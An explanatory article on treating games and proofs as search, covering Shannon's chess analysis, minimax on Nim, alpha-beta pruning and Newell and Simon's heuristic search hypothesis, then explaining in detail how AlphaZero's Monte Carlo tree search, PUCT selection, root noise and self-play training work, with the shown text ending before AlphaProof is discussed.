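# Game-playing and mathematical proof as search: how AlphaZero and AlphaProof work, and whether they think as people do

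## What it means to treat a problem as search

AlphaZero and AlphaProof are AI systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaProof, announced in 2024, proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Both systems treat their task as a search, in which they generate possible sequences of moves or proof steps, compare where those sequences lead, and pick one. A neural network steers the search toward promising options, and the results train the network.

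The idea of search is much older than AlphaZero or AlphaProof, and so is the question of whether a machine that searches well is thinking. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that most people believe skilful chess requires thought. A machine that played well would therefore force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what we mean by thinking.

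### The parts of a search problem

A search problem has four parts:

1. A set of *states*. A state is a complete description of where the problem stands.
2. For each state $s$, a set of *actions* $A(s)$, the steps that the rules permit there.
3. A rule $T(s,a)$ that gives the new state after action $a$ in state $s$.
4. A test that recognizes when the problem is over and, in a game, who won.

To be complete, as the first item requires, a chess state must include more than the positions of the pieces. Shannon lists what else a program must record: whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which affects one special pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because fifty without either is a draw). If a program omits any of these, it can't distinguish between some situations that the rules treat differently.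 Shannon ignores the rule that a position's third appearance is a draw, because the state would then have to include a history of the game.

With these four parts, a computer can build a tree. The present state is the root, each action makes a branch to a new state, and branching stops at states that pass the test for the end. In a puzzle or a proof, a path from the root to a successful end is a solution. In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every other step, so a player who wants to be sure of winning needs an answer to every possible reply.

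### A game small enough to finish

In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles. A player may take as many as they like, but only from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the game starts with a pile of three and a pile of two, written (3,2). The order of the piles makes no difference, so (2,3) is the same position. Only nine positions can occur, and one can label them all by working backward from the end.

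The empty position is lost for the player whose turn it is, because the opponent has just taken the last match. Any other position is won if *at least one* move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if *every* move leaves the opponent in a won position.

| Position | Possible next positions | For the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | lost | |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | won | to (0,0) |
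| (2,0) | (1,0), (0,0) | won | to (0,0) |
| (3,0) | (2,0), (1,0), (0,0) | won | to (0,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | lost | |
| (2,1) | (2,0), (1,1), (1,0) | won | to (1,1) |
| (3,1) | (3,0), (2,1), (1,1), (1,0) | won | to (1,1) |
| (2,2) | (2,1), (2,0) | lost | |
| (3,2) | (3,1), (3,0), (2,2), (2,1), (2,0) | won | to (2,2) |

So the first player wins by taking one match from the larger pile, and afterwards by making the piles equal again at every turn.

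This procedure is *minimax*. Score a position +1 if the player to move wins with best play and −1 if that player loses, and the whole table follows from one equation:

$$v(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \, -v(T(s,a))$$

The minus sign is there because the players alternate, and what is good for one is bad for the other. The same reasoning works with scores finer than just won or lost. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies limit White to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

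Nim also has a shortcut. Write the pile sizes in binary, one under the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. Otherwise, the position is winning. For (3,2) the rows are 11 and 10. The right-hand column contains a single one, so the position is winning, which matches the table. For (2,2) the rows are 10 and 10, so the position is losing. A machine using this formula only needs to look one move ahead, and Westinghouse exhibited one at the New York World's Fair. Shannon knew of no such formula for chess and doubted that one would ever be found.

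### Why chess and Go do not yield to the same treatment

In principle the backward labelling works for chess too. The game involves no chance, both players see everything, and the fifty-move rule stops it from going on forever. With perfect play, every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. In practice, the tree is too large to label this way.

The *branching factor*, $b$, is the number of actions available in a typical state. If a typical game lasts $d$ turns, the tree contains about $b^d$ sequences of moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo, gives $b \approx 35$ and $d \approx 80$ for chess, or roughly $10^{123}$ sequences, and $b \approx 250$ and $d \approx 150$ for Go, or roughly $10^{360}$.

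Shannon had reached nearly the same figure for chess by a rougher route. With about thirty legal moves per turn, one move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give $10^{120}$. At one sequence per microsecond, Shannon wrote, the first move would take over $10^{90}$ years. (This is true but generous to the machine: the division actually comes to about $10^{106}$.)

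Faster hardware barely helps, because the tree grows exponentially with depth. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two turns further ahead in chess and little more than one in Go.

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so merging duplicates saves work. The Nim example has 26 different complete games but only nine positions. Merging also shrinks the chess problem enormously, but by Shannon's estimate around $10^{43}$ positions remain, which is still far too many to store. Exact labelling is possible when few pieces remain, and databases now hold the correct result for every ending with seven or fewer pieces on the board.

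### Looking at less of the tree

A program can skip part of the tree without losing accuracy. In Shannon's illustration with nine outcomes, White has examined the first move and found it worth +1. If the first Black reply to the second move scores −7, Black can hold White to −7 or worse there. White will therefore reject that move whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program can skip them. This is called *alpha–beta pruning*, after two bounds that the program updates as it searches: alpha is the score that the maximizing player can already guarantee, and beta is the corresponding bound for the minimizing player. When the bounds meet or cross, the rest of the branch cannot affect the result.

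Alpha–beta pruning gives the same value as full minimax. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the best move always comes first, the number of end positions examined falls from $b^d$ to about $2b^{d/2}$, where $b$ is the number of moves available at each turn and $d$ is the number of turns. With 35 moves available at each turn, four turns of chess lead to about 1.5 million end positions, and the program would examine fewer than 2,500 of them. Even this ideal pruning leaves about $10^{62}$ sequences for a whole game of chess, so a practical program has to accept some risk of error.

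A game-playing program can reduce its search by stopping early and estimating who is winning, or by ignoring most of the legal moves.

Shannon's paper contains a version of both. It offers a scoring formula for positions where the search stops early. The formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. A program that searches every line of play to a fixed depth and then applies this formula follows what Shannon called a type A strategy. Shannon thought this was a poor strategy. Searching three moves deep for each side requires about a billion evaluations, which would take more than sixteen minutes per move even at a microsecond each.

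The formula also goes wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and the program stops searching there, it shows White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take a queen back.

The improved type B strategy stops only at reasonably quiet positions and uses a second function to decide which moves are worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacks get high marks, defensive moves get middling ones, and the mark a move needs rises as the search goes deeper. A crude filter could throw out some of the strongest moves in chess, which look terrible at first because they leave a piece where the opponent can take it, before the search could reach the positions that justify them.

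In current terminology, a *value* is an estimate of how well things will turn out from a state, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns each action a probability of being worth trying. A good value reduces the depth of the tree and a good policy reduces its breadth. Silver and colleagues describe their own program in these terms, so the basic scheme had changed little in 66 years, although the methods for obtaining the two functions had changed. Programs that stopped searching early and relied on an estimate had become superhuman at chess, checkers and othello, but researchers believed the approach was intractable in Go. Counting pieces gives a decent first guess in chess, but the worth of a stone in Go depends on which groups will survive and connect, and this may only become clear dozens of moves later. Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising branches, got Go programs as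 far as strong amateur play.

### Games and proofs under one description

Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to progress on other problems, and his paper lists machines for symbolic mathematics and logical deduction among them. Chess was a convenient place to start because its permitted moves and its goal are both sharply defined.

The search for a formal proof can be defined just as precisely. In symbolic logic, the state can be the set of formulas established so far, the actions are the rules of inference, and the test is whether the target formula has appeared. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) specified a system for discovering such proofs, generally known as the Logic Theorist. It relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but carry no guarantee, whereas the computing of the day mostly relied on systematic algorithms, which follow a fixed procedure.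 Newell and Simon modelled these heuristics on methods similar to those observed in people.

Nearly two decades later, Newell and Simon turned this practice into a general claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They held that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. (In the four-part definition above, the actions and the rule $T$ generate the candidates.) Their *heuristic search hypothesis* concerns what they called physical symbol systems, which are machines that store patterns standing for things and run processes that create and change those patterns. They counted both computers and people among them. According to the hypothesis, such a system solves problems intelligently by searching, which means that it builds patterns and changes them step by step until one of them is a solution.

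Newell and Simon hold that intelligence lies in choosing well what to do next, and that a large search is a sign that the system lacked the knowledge to avoid it. One could solve the equation $AX + B = CX + D$ by trying numbers at random until one fits. A student who knows algebra subtracts $CX$ from both sides, then $B$, then divides by $A - C$, and reaches the answer without a wrong turn. By Newell and Simon's definition, the student is still searching, but with a branching factor of one.

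The lecture takes its examples from both chess and theorem proving, and it reports that exponentially growing search trees were an obstacle in both. Some researchers in theorem proving had resisted heuristics because they wanted methods that would provably find a proof whenever one existed. But the growth kept overwhelming their programs, and the field adopted heuristics after all. Newell and Simon also note that a search in chess serves to evaluate a move, so most of the tree is of no further use once the player has moved, whereas in theorem proving the path that the search finds is the proof.

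In 1976, the evidence supported the hypothesis only moderately. Newell and Simon presented it as an empirical generalization, and by their own account few programs had reached expert level at anything. The chess programs of the time, and some of the theorem provers, performed like competent amateurs. Newell and Simon also thought brute-force chess was unpromising, which proved too pessimistic. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a handcrafted evaluation function and a search vastly larger than any human player's. That result is consistent with the idea that search solves problems, but harder to reconcile with the idea that a strong player must search sparingly. Whether people solve problems by search is a separate question that requires evidence from people.

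### From written judgment to learned judgment

Shannon wrote the scoring formula by hand and called its coefficients rough estimates. He thought the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He mentioned in passing that a higher-level program could adjust the coefficients according to the results of the games and keep the values that won most often. He thought this was possible but saw no practical way to do it.

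The suggestion is recognizably *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make actions with good results more likely. Programs now usually adjust a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights rather than Shannon's handful of coefficients. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones, so programmers don't have to specify what makes a position good.

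Silver and colleagues trained one network to supply the policy for Go and another to supply the value, and combined them with Monte Carlo tree search. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In that match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

For proofs, the natural counterpart is a *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment. A proof step in a formal language is a short piece of text, so a language model can propose steps and assign a probability to each, as a policy must in a search.

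## How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero gets its policy and value from a single neural network and uses both to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs many *simulations*, each of which follows a path down the tree from the current position, usually adds one new position at the end, and updates the statistics of the moves along the way. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move it tried in the most simulations.

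DeepMind had the basic version of this design in AlphaGo by 2015, simplified it for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and then used the simplified search almost unchanged for chess and shogi in AlphaZero. The fullest description of the search is in the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

### The network's two outputs

The network computes

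$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and the value $v$ is a number between −1 and 1.

AlphaZero's neural network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids show where each player's six kinds of piece stand, and two show whether the position had occurred before. Seven more grids give the side to move, the castling rights, the move number and the number of moves without progress. The grids cover everything on Shannon's list of what a chess state must record, and also repetition, which Shannon left out.

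The network outputs its policy as 73 grids. Each grid represents one way of moving, and each square on it represents the square a piece starts from. There are 56 grids for moves along a line (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to a rook, bishop or knight. That makes 4,672 conceivable moves, most of them illegal in any given position. The program uses the rules of the game to set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so the network only has to estimate how promising each legal move is.

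The value is the expected result for the player to move, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.2 could mean a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, or a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of a draw.

The network produces both outputs without looking ahead. It performs the same fixed calculation on every position, using weights learned from AlphaZero's games against itself.

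### One simulation, step by step

For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, the program stores four numbers: the network's probability $P(s,a)$, called the *prior* because it is computed before the move is searched; the number of visits $N(s,a)$; the total value $W(s,a)$ from those visits; and the average value $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$. In AlphaGo Zero, $N$, $W$ and $Q$ all start at zero.

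A simulation then has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, by a formula that the next subsection explains, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds this position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the priors for the new moves, and the value output becomes the result of the simulation. If the game is over at this point, the rules supply the result instead.
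4. **Backing up.** It goes back along the path to the root. For every move on the path, it adds one to the visit count, adds the result to the total, and recalculates the average.

The result changes sign at every level on the way up, as in the minimax equation.

The next simulation starts from the root again with the updated numbers. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. After each move, the new position becomes the root, and the program keeps the part of the tree below it and discards the rest.

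Running the network is slow, so AlphaGo Zero runs several simulations at once and sends positions to the network in batches of eight. These parallel simulations would tend to follow the same path, so the program temporarily counts each simulation in progress as a loss for the moves on its path. This *virtual loss* encourages the other simulations to try different moves, and the program replaces it with the real value once the position has been evaluated.

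### Which branch to explore next

The selection step faces the same problem as a gambler with a row of slot machines and no knowledge of how much each one pays. Playing the machine with the best record so far makes use of what the gambler knows. Playing the others might reveal a better one. AlphaZero balances the two with a formula called PUCT, which gives each move the score

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

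- $Q$ is the move's average value so far.
- $P$ is its prior.
- $n$ is the number of visits to this move.
- $N$ is the number of visits to all the moves from this position together.
- $c$ sets how much weight exploration gets.

Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

Suppose $c = 1.5$ and a position allows three moves, A, B and C. The search has visited A three times, B once, and C never, so $N = 4$ and $\sqrt{N} = 2$.

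| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $n$ | Value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | **0.85** |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B has the highest score, so the simulation explores B. It continues with the opponent's most promising reply and reaches a new position, which the network values at −0.20 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The reply is stronger than the network's first evaluation of B suggested, so B's value falls to 0.10, the average of 0.40 and −0.20. With $N = 5$, the new scores are about 0.60 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.34 for C, so the next simulation explores A.

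C's score rose from 0.30 to 0.34, even though the search had not visited it, because $\sqrt{N}$ grew. If A and B both kept returning 0.10, the eleventh visit would go to C.

The formula also determines how the visits divide up in a long search. Visiting the move with the highest score tends to lower that score, because $n$ goes up, while the bonuses of all the other moves creep up. Over many visits the scores therefore approach a common level, $L$. Setting the formula equal to $L$ and solving for $n$ gives

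$$1 + n = \frac{c \, P \sqrt{N}}{L - Q}$$

So moves of equal value get visits roughly in proportion to their priors, and a move gets more visits the closer its value is to $L$. The priors matter a lot early on, but the values eventually matter more. Suppose A's value settles at 0.3 and the values of B and C at 0.1. After 800 visits, A would have about 730, B about 53 and C about 17. After a million, B and C together would have only about 3,000.

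*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that the visit counts track the solution to the optimization problem of finding probabilities that give a high average value without straying too far from the network's policy. This is somewhat surprising, because the formula's designers handcrafted it without that problem in mind.

Three details complicate the simple formula:

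- **The exploration weight $c$ isn't really constant.** In AlphaZero it grows with the number of visits. *Chess AI* (2021) gives it as $\log\frac{1+N+c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}$. With a base of 19,652, the value that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) adopts, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 after 800 visits but about 3.9 after a million. The growth therefore matters in long searches and hardly at all in training.
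- **An untried move starts at zero, which is also the value of an even position.** When every move tried so far looks bad, an untried one looks better by comparison, so the search spreads out. When a player already has a good move, the search stays narrow.
- **On the first choice from a new position, $N$ is zero and so is every score.** *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) defines $N$ as the number of visits to the position itself. On that definition the visit that created the position counts as one, and the first choice goes to the move with the highest prior.

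### From visit counts to a move

At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{n_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n_b^{1/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how much the choice varies. At $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are proportional to the visits, so visit counts of 730, 53 and 17 become 91%, 7% and 2%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most visited move. AlphaZero plays the most visited move in matches, but in training it chooses in proportion to the visits so that its games differ. AlphaGo Zero chose this way only for the first 30 moves of each training game, then switched to a temperature near zero.

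It may seem odd to choose by visits when the program also has an estimate of each move's value. The reason, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo paper, is that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. The worked example contains one. After four visits, B had by far the highest value, but that value rested on a single evaluation, and one more visit cut it from 0.40 to 0.10. A program that chose by value would have played B if the search had stopped a moment earlier. To collect a lot of visits, a move has to keep its score up while the search keeps testing it. (AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move and the highest-valued move disagreed.)

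*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows a full-scale search from a position in one of AlphaZero's games against the chess program Stockfish. It prints the ten most visited positions in the tree after 100 simulations, after 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search explored advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually played a different pawn advance, to d5.

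### Why training adds noise at the root

Because the search relies on the priors to keep the tree narrow, it can miss strong moves during training. Suppose the network gives a strong move a prior of 0.001. With $c = 1.5$, the move's score is still only about 0.04 after 800 visits to other moves. If another move's score stays above that, the search never tries the strong move. The network learns to imitate the search, so it would keep giving the move a low prior, and the mistake could persist indefinitely.

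To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a$$

AlphaGo Zero used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so a quarter of each prior comes from the noise. The noise $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a *Dirichlet distribution* set so that most of the probability lands on a few moves and the others get almost none. If the neglected move draws 0.4, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.10, the same as C's in the example, which is enough for it to get some visits.

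The noise affects only which moves the search tries. If a move turns out badly, its value drops and the search visits other moves instead. Silver and colleagues write that "the search may still overrule bad moves". The noise setting depends on how many moves a game typically allows. AlphaZero used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Apart from this noise, the 2017 version of AlphaZero used the same search settings for all three games.

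Noise sends some visits to moves that aren't worth searching, and these visits enter the probabilities that the network learns to copy. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this slows learning, as does the random choice of moves during training games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) nevertheless describes an AlphaZero that still combines PUCT, visit counts and Dirichlet noise at the root.

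### What happened to the random playouts

"Monte Carlo" in the name refers to random sampling, which AlphaZero's search uses very little. The name is left over from earlier programs, which had no good way of judging a position in the middle of a game. When such a program reached a new position, it quickly played out the rest of the game, choosing moves for both sides from a simple and partly random policy, and recorded who won. The result of one *playout* (also called a rollout) is weak evidence of the position's value, but the average of many gives a useful estimate. The method is attractive because it requires only the rules and some way of picking moves quickly.

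Many of these programs chose branches with an older formula called UCT, in which the bonus depends only on visit counts:

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Without a prior in the formula, the bonus is infinite for every untried move ($n = 0$), so the search has to try every move once before it tries any move twice. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, this would use almost a third of an 800-simulation search at the root alone. With PUCT, the search can leave most of those moves untried. Go programs before AlphaGo already favoured likely moves in other ways, but with much simpler policies.

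AlphaGo kept the playouts and added neural networks. One network, trained on human games, supplied the priors. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time and took 3 milliseconds to run, which is far too slow for playing out whole games. For the playouts, AlphaGo used a much cruder policy based on small patterns of stones. That policy was right only 24% of the time but needed just 2 microseconds per move. AlphaGo then valued each new position as

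$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

where $v$ is the estimate from a separate value network, $z$ is the result of one playout, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so that each counts for half.

Silver and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by running versions without that part. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
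|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Playouts but no value network | 2,416 |
| Value network but no playouts | 2,177 |
| Both, but with simple pattern-based priors | 2,077 |

In 2016, playouts were more useful than the value network, and combining them worked much better than using either alone. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the two making different kinds of error. The value network approximates the result of games between strong players. A playout ends in a position that the rules can score exactly, but the moves leading to it are weak. The last row of the table shows that good priors mattered even more than either way of judging positions.

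A stronger player doesn't necessarily supply better priors, though. DeepMind had also trained a policy network further through games against earlier versions of itself. This network beat the one trained only on human games more than 80% of the time, yet it made AlphaGo weaker when it supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to compare, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best move.

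AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and relied on the network's value. It also took only the stones on the board as input, without the features engineers had designed for AlphaGo, and used one network instead of two (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Merging the networks made move predictions slightly less accurate but values more accurate, and it added about 600 Elo points in a test by Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero also immediately added each new position to the tree, whereas AlphaGo waited until a move had reached a threshold number of visits.

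It is hard to tell how much removing the playouts helped or hurt, because so much else changed. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program with the same kind of network and search, kept the playouts and was weaker than AlphaGo Zero, but it also kept the hand-designed features and started its training from human games. Removing the playouts more clearly made the program much easier to adapt to other games, since a playout policy for Go is useless in chess.

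### Averages instead of minimax

When AlphaZero appeared, the strongest chess programs had used alpha–beta search for at least four decades. Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent, was one of them. It searched past captures and checks until it reached a quiet position, then scored that position with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, as Shannon had proposed. It also used many chess-specific rules to search unpromising moves less deeply.

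The deeper difference is that alpha–beta search combines evaluations by computing the minimax value, whereas AlphaZero's $Q$ is an average over all the positions evaluated beneath the move.

AlphaZero's average gives more weight to the opponent's stronger replies, because PUCT selects those replies by their value to the opponent. Suppose that Black has three replies to a move by White, worth 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to White. Black will choose the last one, so the minimax value is −0.5, while a plain average of the three is about 0.17. If 90 of 100 simulations go to Black's best reply, AlphaZero's average is −0.40, and it moves closer to −0.5 as the search continues.

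Averaging has an advantage over minimax when the evaluations contain errors. Suppose that Black has ten replies, all truly worth 0, and that the network's error on each is equally likely to be anything between −0.3 and 0.3. Minimax takes the lowest of the ten estimates, which will be about −0.25 on average, so it passes the largest error in Black's favour up the tree. The average of the ten will usually be close to 0. Silver and colleagues give this as a reason why Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks, which can represent more than a weighted sum can but may also produce odd errors. However, errors cancel only if they are reasonably independent. If the network's estimates are wrong for a type of position, and most of the positions beneath a move are of that type, the average will be wrong too.

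AlphaZero can also misjudge a move that is refuted by a single unlikely-looking reply. If the reply has a tiny prior, the search may not try it in time. Pure alpha–beta search to the same depth can't miss the reply this way, although Stockfish's additional shortcuts carry some risk of missing it.

As Silver and colleagues concluded, AlphaZero's success called into question the belief that alpha–beta search is inherently better for chess, but it didn't show that alpha–beta is inherently worse. Stockfish has since replaced its handcrafted evaluation with a small, fast neural network while keeping alpha–beta search, and it has pulled ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods.

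### Positions per second

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against about 60 million for Stockfish. These figures appear in both the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues and DeepMind's post *AlphaZero* from the same year. The 2017 preprint gave 80,000 and 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero also examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 25 million for the champion program Elmo.

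In one minute, AlphaZero would examine 3.6 million chess positions and Stockfish 3.6 billion. With 35 moves available at each turn, AlphaZero could examine every line to a depth of only about four turns, and Stockfish to about six. Both programs look much further ahead along the lines that matter, so they must skip most of the tree. AlphaZero skips far more than Stockfish and relies on its network to choose which lines to examine. Silver and colleagues connect this selectivity with Shannon's 1950 proposal, presumably the type B strategy.

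The thousandfold gap doesn't measure how much computing each program did, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations is a pass through a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's weighted sum. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish couldn't use.

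## How AlphaZero learns from its own searches

AlphaZero's network estimates which move is best, and the search improves on that estimate. In the worked example, the network gave move A a prior of 60%, and after 800 simulations 91% of the visits had gone to A because it led to better positions. Training adjusts the network to give A a prior closer to 91% in that position and in similar ones. The next search starts from better priors and spends fewer simulations on poor moves, so its result is usually better, and the network learns from that result too.

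The positions come from *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides of every game. AlphaZero started with random weights and used no human games.

This is a version of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does (policy evaluation) and using those estimates to choose better actions (policy improvement). In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues use the search for both steps. Its visit counts supply the improved policy, and the results of games played with the search show how good that policy is.

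### One game, from first move to training data

Suppose AlphaZero starts a training game of chess. White has 20 legal moves. The program adds noise to the network's priors for these moves, runs 800 simulations and counts the visits to each move. Perhaps 320 went to the pawn move e4, 240 to the pawn move d4, 120 to a knight move, and 120 to the other 17 moves together. Each move's share of the visits is its probability in the search's policy, $\pi$. The program saves the position with all 20 shares, then picks a move at random, using the shares as probabilities. If it picks d4, the same network then guides a search for Black's reply.

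White gives checkmate on move 48. The program can now add the result, $z$, to every position it saved: +1 for the 48 positions where White was to move, and −1 for the 47 where Black was. The game produced 95 training examples of the form $(s, \pi, z)$. It took about four seconds, at the 40 milliseconds per move that Silver and colleagues report for chess training.

Every position in a game gets the same result $z$, even if a blunder on move 40 decided the game, so $z$ is a noisy label for an early position. The noise averages out only over many games. The policy target is more specific, because AlphaZero runs a separate search for each position.

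Meanwhile, the training process repeatedly draws a random batch of positions from recent games and adjusts the network's weights slightly. For chess, AlphaZero took 700,000 of these steps, with 4,096 positions in each, and played 44 million games. This took nine hours with 5,000 tensor processing units generating games, or about five years of work for a single chip. Only 64 newer chips were used to adjust the network, so most of the hardware was running searches.

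As an additional safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested its latest network every 1,000 training steps by playing it against the best one so far. The latest network took over the job of generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400 test games, which an equally strong network would do by luck about one time in fifty. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. AlphaGo Zero also resigned hopeless games to save time, but played a tenth of its games to the end to check that it wasn't resigning games it could have won.

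### The loss function

A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Training works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both use

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

**The value term, $(z-v)^2$,** compares the predicted result with the actual one. Suppose the player to move wins 60% of games from one kind of position and loses the rest. A prediction of 0.2 gives an error of 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss, or 0.96 on average. Any other prediction does worse. For example, 0 gives an average error of 1, and 1 gives 1.6. The best prediction is always the average result, which is what the value is supposed to be.

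**The policy term, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$,** is the *cross-entropy* between the search's policy and the network's. It is smallest when the two are identical. If the network gives moves A, B and C priors of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 730, 53 and 17 times, the term is about 0.59. It would fall to about 0.35 if the network's probabilities matched the visit proportions exactly. Training adjusts each move's probability according to the difference between $\pi_a$ and $p_a$, so here it raises A's and lowers B's and C's.

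**The regularization term, $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$,** adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the total by a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages large weights and makes it harder for the network to memorize particular games instead of learning general patterns.

The policy target could have been only the move that the search preferred. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared the two options in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained one network on the preferred move alone and another on the full visit shares. Both networks predicted the preferred move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares indicate when two moves are almost equally good and confusing them does little harm,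 so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

### Why copying the search improves play

Anthony and colleagues developed the same loop independently of DeepMind and called it *expert iteration*. The search is the expert, which finds a strong move in one position at a time, and the network is the apprentice, which generalizes from those moves to positions not yet searched. The improved network then guides later searches.

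Their Hex experiments tested both halves of the loop. They first trained a network to copy a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the trained network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so it played about as well as that search. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided version beat the plain one in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but the gain was worth the extra time, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

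Over the whole training loop, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. When each program ran 10,000 simulations, the final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, but a newer and considerably stronger version of MoHex already existed.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect improvement. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, which showed that visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem, gives the problem in this form:

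$$\max_{y}\; \sum_a y_a Q_a \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k+N}$$

Here $y$ is any set of probabilities for the $k$ legal moves, and $c$ is the exploration weight from PUCT rather than the constant in the loss. $\mathrm{KL}(p,y)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much $y$ differs from the network's policy $p$. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

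The network's policy is one of the candidates for $y$ and has no penalty. The winning candidate must score at least as well even after its penalty, so its average value can't be lower than that of the network's policy. In the example where A is worth 0.3 and B and C are worth 0.1, the network's policy has an average value of 0.22 and the search's policy about 0.28.

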